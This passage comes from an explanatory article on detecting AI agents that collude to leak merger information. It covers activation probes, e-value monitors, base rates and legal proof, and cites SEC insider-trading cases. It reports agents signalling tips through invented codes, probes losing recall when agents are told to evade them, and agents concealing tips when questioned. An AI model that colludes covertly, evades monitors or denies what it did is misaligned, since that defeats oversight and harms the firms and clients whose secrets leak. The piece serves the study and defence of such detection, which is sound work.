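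"Audit the Whisper" collects evidence over repeated runs with fixed groups of agents. Repetition helps when the same agents work together every day, but a bank that runs a daily test with a 1% false-positive rate will eventually accuse honest agents by chance.

Rose and colleagues explain a way to prevent this. Each period, the monitor converts its evidence into a number *e* that averages at most 1 if the agents are honest. It multiplies these numbers together:

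*W* = *e*₁ × *e*₂ × … × *e*ₜ

The monitor raises the alarm when *W* reaches 1/α. Ville's inequality guarantees that the probability of honest agents ever triggering the alarm is at most α, however often the monitor checks *W*. At α = 1%, the threshold is 100. If every weekly report gives *e* = 1.5, *W* passes 100 in the twelfth week. At that rate, the monitor would catch a pair of agents that signals for a year, but a pair that sends only one tip would be finished long before the alarm.

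### Reading the model's activations

Probes are small classifiers that researchers train to recognise some property, such as dishonesty, from a model's activations rather than from the messages.

Rose and colleagues built NARCBench, a benchmark for testing probes on groups of agents. In its basic version, four agents discuss a case and vote between two options. In the collusive runs, two of them have a private channel and instructions to secretly steer the vote. There are 50 scenarios in 17 fields, each run with and without collusion.

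Training produces a direction *d* in activation space along which colluding and honest agents differ most. An agent's score is *s* = *z* · *d*, where *z* is its activations. The monitor then combines the four agents' scores, for example by taking the highest or subtracting the average of the bottom two from the average of the top two. Scores of 2.1, 1.9, 0.2 and 0.0 give a difference of 1.9, which suggests that two agents are doing something the other two are not.

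Rose and colleagues also tested the probes, which had trained only on committees, on hidden codes in a blackjack game. One agent counted cards and signalled the count through ordinary table talk, and its partner adjusted its bets. The agents invented a new code for each of the 20 collusive runs, and the test also included 20 honest runs. Rose and colleagues measured success by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen collusive run scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. The best method scored 0.99 to 1.00 on all four models they tested. Claude Sonnet, given the transcripts and examples from the committee task, caught 11 of the 20 collusive runs.

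When Rose and colleagues tested the probes in environments built by others, where agents colluded without being told to, the probes transferred only partially. In one of those environments, just 2 of 229 collusive episodes mentioned the coordination in the transcript, so reading the messages would not have helped much either.

Even the near-perfect blackjack result should be treated with some caution. The best way of combining scores varied between tasks, so a bank that had to choose one in advance should expect worse results. Twenty honest runs are also too few to establish a low false-positive rate, because a detector that raised no false alarms in them could still raise false alarms in up to about 14% of honest runs overall.

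A more serious objection is that the probes may detect the instruction to collude rather than the collusion itself. Mohsin and Rahman (2026) tested this in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* by adding agents that received the same instruction but refused it. In a new set of 2,500 committee discussions, a probe trained by the NARCBench method could not tell colluders from refusers (AUROC 0.46). At a threshold that allowed false alarms in 1% of innocent discussions, the probe caught 6% of attempts to collude. Their reconstruction of another published detector, AcMAS, flagged 88% of colluders and 85% of refusers.

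Training a probe with refusers among the innocent examples raised the share of attempts it caught to 86%. The probe then separated colluders from refusers perfectly, but its AUROC fell to 0.61 when Mohsin and Rahman deleted the instruction and the private messages from the text and ran the model again. A different probe, trained on agents that had the same prompt and could choose whether to collude, still had an AUROC of 0.73 without the instruction but caught only 45% of attempts at the 1% rate. Recall also fell from 87% to 71% when Mohsin and Rahman warned the agents about the probe, and to 55% when they told the colluders to evade it.

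This result is disappointing for an engineer who wants to stop collusion, but it may be useful to an investigator, because somebody must have written the instruction. If a probe shows that the bank's agent was probably under a secret instruction, investigators can look for the person who wrote it. If that person was a banker, the case becomes version (b). But the agent may have refused, so the alarm alone doesn't show that any information left the bank.

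The probes are less useful for version (c), where there is no instruction to find. Mohsin and Rahman did detect a collusive goal they had trained into a model's weights, with an AUROC of 0.995 against agents trained to be honest. But at the threshold carried over from earlier tests, the same probe flagged 21–28% of the innocent runs. On published examples of collusion that arose on its own and in the open, the probe did no better than chance, while a simple word-counting classifier reached 0.89.

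All these probes need the activations of every agent in the group. Mohsin and Rahman point out that this rules out systems built on closed models, which customers can use only by sending text and receiving replies. Nobody has to store the activations in advance, since anyone with the model's weights can recompute them from the logged text. But a bank that uses a closed model would have to ask the model's developer to do this, and would have no access to the fund's agent.

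### Starting from the trade

The SEC can start at the other end of the chain, with the trades. It has access to the Consolidated Audit Trail, a database that records orders in American stocks and options from placement to execution, across brokers and exchanges. This kind of surveillance works the same way whether the tip travelled by telephone, in plain text or in a note about meeting rooms.

The SEC's Market Abuse Unit examined this audit trail data when it investigated Chetram Balli, a document-processing specialist at a New York law firm. AiSeek's *SEC charges Chetram Balli with insider trading* (2026) reports that the agency sued him on November 12, 2026. The SEC alleges that he traded on confidential merger news at least eight times between May 2025 and October 2026 and made about $55,000.

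The firm was Cravath, Swaine & Moore, where Balli had worked since 1989 (Colliander, 2026, *Han såg miljardaffärerna först*). He drafted and revised legal documents and filed clients' papers with the SEC. Prosecutors link him to five deals, including Paramount's $110 billion purchase of Warner Bros. Discovery. Law360's *Ex-Cravath Staffer Charged With Insider Trading* reports his arrest on related criminal charges. Five days later, he was reportedly considering a plea deal (Robert, 2026, *Former Cravath employee considers plea deal after insider trading charges*). The SEC's claims remain allegations.

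The alleged profit averages less than $7,000 a trade, which is tiny next to the size of the deals. Repetition may be what makes such small trades visible. Suppose there are 10 million accounts, and each has a 1% chance of buying a given takeover target in the week before the announcement for innocent reasons. If these chances are independent, the number of innocent accounts with a perfect record falls quickly:

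| Deals in a row | Innocent accounts that bought before every one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 100,000 |
| 2 | 1,000 |
| 3 | 10 |
| 4 | 0.1 |

Real accounts do not trade independently. A fund that specialises in likely takeover targets will buy ahead of many announcements through honest research. AI agents could make this problem worse, since customers of different brokers often use the same model, and their agents may all buy the same shares on the same morning. The first row also suggests that version (d) would be hard to detect, because if the fund's agent buys ahead of only one deal, it is one account among 100,000.

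Investigators need something else to connect the trader with the source. In Balli's case, the link was his job. In an earlier case, it was access records. The SEC's *Law Firm Partner and Neighbor Charged in $1 Million Insider Trading Scheme* (2017) alleges that Walter Little, a partner at an international law firm, opened confidential files about at least 11 coming announcements by clients he neither advised nor billed, then traded before each one and often tipped his neighbour. Luck might explain 11 successful trades, but it would not explain why the trader had opened the matching files beforehand, as the SEC alleges.

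The fund in the running example never opened the bank's files. Its trade leads investigators only to the last link in the chain, and they have to work backwards through the fund's agent, the analyst and the scheduling agent. Each step depends on someone having kept a log.

### Twenty covert conversations in a million

Suppose a bank's agents have a million conversations a year and 20 of them carry hidden tips. A detector catches 90% of those 20 and wrongly flags 1% of the others.

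| | Covert | Innocent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 18 | 10,000 | 10,018 |
| Not flagged | 2 | 989,980 | 989,982 |
| Total | 20 | 999,980 | 1,000,000 |

Only 18 of about 10,000 flags are correct, or roughly 1 in 557. Even with a 1% false-positive rate, a flagged conversation here is 99.8% likely to be innocent, because innocent conversations outnumber covert ones by 50,000 to 1.

A stricter threshold raises the share of flags that are right, but it misses more of the real cases. Mohsin and Rahman's strongest probe caught 70% of attempts at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. Here it would produce 14 correct flags and 1,000 false ones, so about 1.4% of its flags would be right. A detector that caught 18 covert conversations would need a false-positive rate below 0.002% for half of its flags to be right.

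Combining different kinds of evidence works much better. Suppose the SEC gives the bank a list of suspicious purchases, and only 500 of the million conversations could have led to one of them. If all 20 covert conversations are among the 500, the original detector now gives 18 correct flags and about 5 false ones, so 79% of flags are right. The improvement comes from searching a group in which 1 conversation in 25 is covert, instead of 1 in 50,000. This calculation assumes that a suspicious trade does not make an innocent message look covert. It might well do so to an AI monitor that knows about the trade, so the monitor should read the messages before learning about it.

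### What each finding proves

These detectors find codes, instructions, routes and unusual purchases, but none of them tests for insider trading. A lawyer still has to connect the findings with a duty, a benefit and a guilty state of mind.

| Finding | Duty and breach | Tipper's benefit | Knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged message | Nothing | Nothing | Very little |
| High score in the rewording test | Nothing about the sender's duty | Nothing | The recipient agent responded to the wording |
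| Alarm from a probe | Nothing | Nothing | The agent may have had an instruction to collude |
| Log | Who had the news and where it went | Usually nothing | What each agent or person opened, and whether the warning was still attached |
| Well-timed trade | Nothing | The trader's profit, not the tipper's gain | Weak evidence that the trader had the news, stronger if repeated |
| Agent's denial | Nothing | Nothing | Almost nothing unless other evidence contradicts it |

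The benefit column is nearly empty because proof of a benefit comes from bank transfers, friendships and favours, which no monitor of AI agents looks for. The trader's profit can be mistaken for this benefit, but under *Dirks* the tipper must gain. A log showing that the bank's agent disclosed the news on purpose would help only if a court accepted that the agent, or the bank through it, could benefit.

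Logs are the most useful finding in the table because they show whether the news went beyond the people and agents allowed to have it. A log of a fund manager opening the deal notes is close to proof of what he had in front of him. But a log can also help the defence if it shows that the confidentiality warning was gone by then.

A denial from the fund's agent is very weak evidence of innocence. Agents that traded on a tip in the WhiteStone experiments nearly always concealed it, and an innocent agent would deny it too. Suppose guilty agents deny the tip 91% of the time and innocent ones 99% of the time. If an investigator initially thought guilt was 50% likely, a denial should lower that estimate only to 48%. An admission would be stronger evidence, provided innocent agents rarely make false ones.

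If a log later proves the denial false, the agent's account of its trade loses credibility. If the trader were human, a prosecutor would also argue that the lie shows a guilty conscience, which is harder to argue about an agent.

Deliberate concealment by people is better evidence that they knew they shouldn't share the information. Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Willkie Lawyer Pleaded Guilty in M&A Insider-Trading Case* reports allegations of burner phones, encrypted apps and clandestine meetings in another case involving merger lawyers. People rarely go to such trouble to hide news they think they are allowed to share. The same reasoning applies to a banker who writes a secret code into an agent's instructions, but a code that the agents developed themselves is weak evidence of what anyone at the bank or the fund knew.

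A flag can also change what a firm knows from then on. If a compliance officer receives a single flag about a conversation that preceded a suspicious trade and deletes it unread, the SEC can argue recklessness. That argument is much weaker if the officer failed to follow up one of 10,000 flags that were nearly all false. A noisy detector can therefore protect a firm from the charge that it ignored a warning, but a firm that kept a detector because it knew the detector was useless would risk breaching its duty to maintain reasonable controls.

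In version (d), a strong case would combine several findings. The SEC notices the purchase of Brightwater shares. The bank's logs show that its agent read the deal notes an hour before writing about meeting rooms. The fund's agent buys after the original note and not after a reworded one. Together, these findings make a hidden tip much more likely than any one of them would alone, and they could well persuade a civil jury that the news travelled from the bank to the fund. But they don't identify a person who breached a duty. Investigators would still need to find who supplied the code and then show what that person gained.

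### What a clean result leaves open

In the example of a million conversations, the detector leaves 989,982 unflagged, of which 2 are covert. A clean result therefore lowers the chance that a conversation is covert from 1 in 50,000 to about 1 in 495,000. This reduction depends on the 90% detection rate. If the agents use a new code that the detector catches only 1% of the time, it flags covert and innocent conversations at the same rate, and a clean result doesn't change the chance that a conversation is covert. The same is true of any monitor that relies only on reading messages, if the hidden messages are statistically identical to ordinary ones.

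A score near zero in the rewording test can mean that the agents have no code, that their code is in the meaning rather than the wording, or that they are colluding but behave differently when they suspect a replay. It could also mean that the outsider knows the code. The outsider is a copy of the partner's model, so if both agents follow a convention that the model learned in training, the outsider also reacts to the wording, and the difference between its reaction and the partner's shrinks.

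Detectors of covert messages can also miss a leak that nobody tried to hide. The summary in version (a) includes a plain English statement that Arden's board will approve the bid. It contains no code, no instruction to collude, and nothing that the partner would understand differently from an outsider. A filter for deal information might catch the sentence, but a bank with only a collusion detector would get no alert.

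The absence of a suspicious trade proves even less about the earlier links in the chain. If a fund learns of the takeover and keeps the Brightwater shares it already owns, it places no order for the SEC to notice, but the bank has still lost control of its client's secret.
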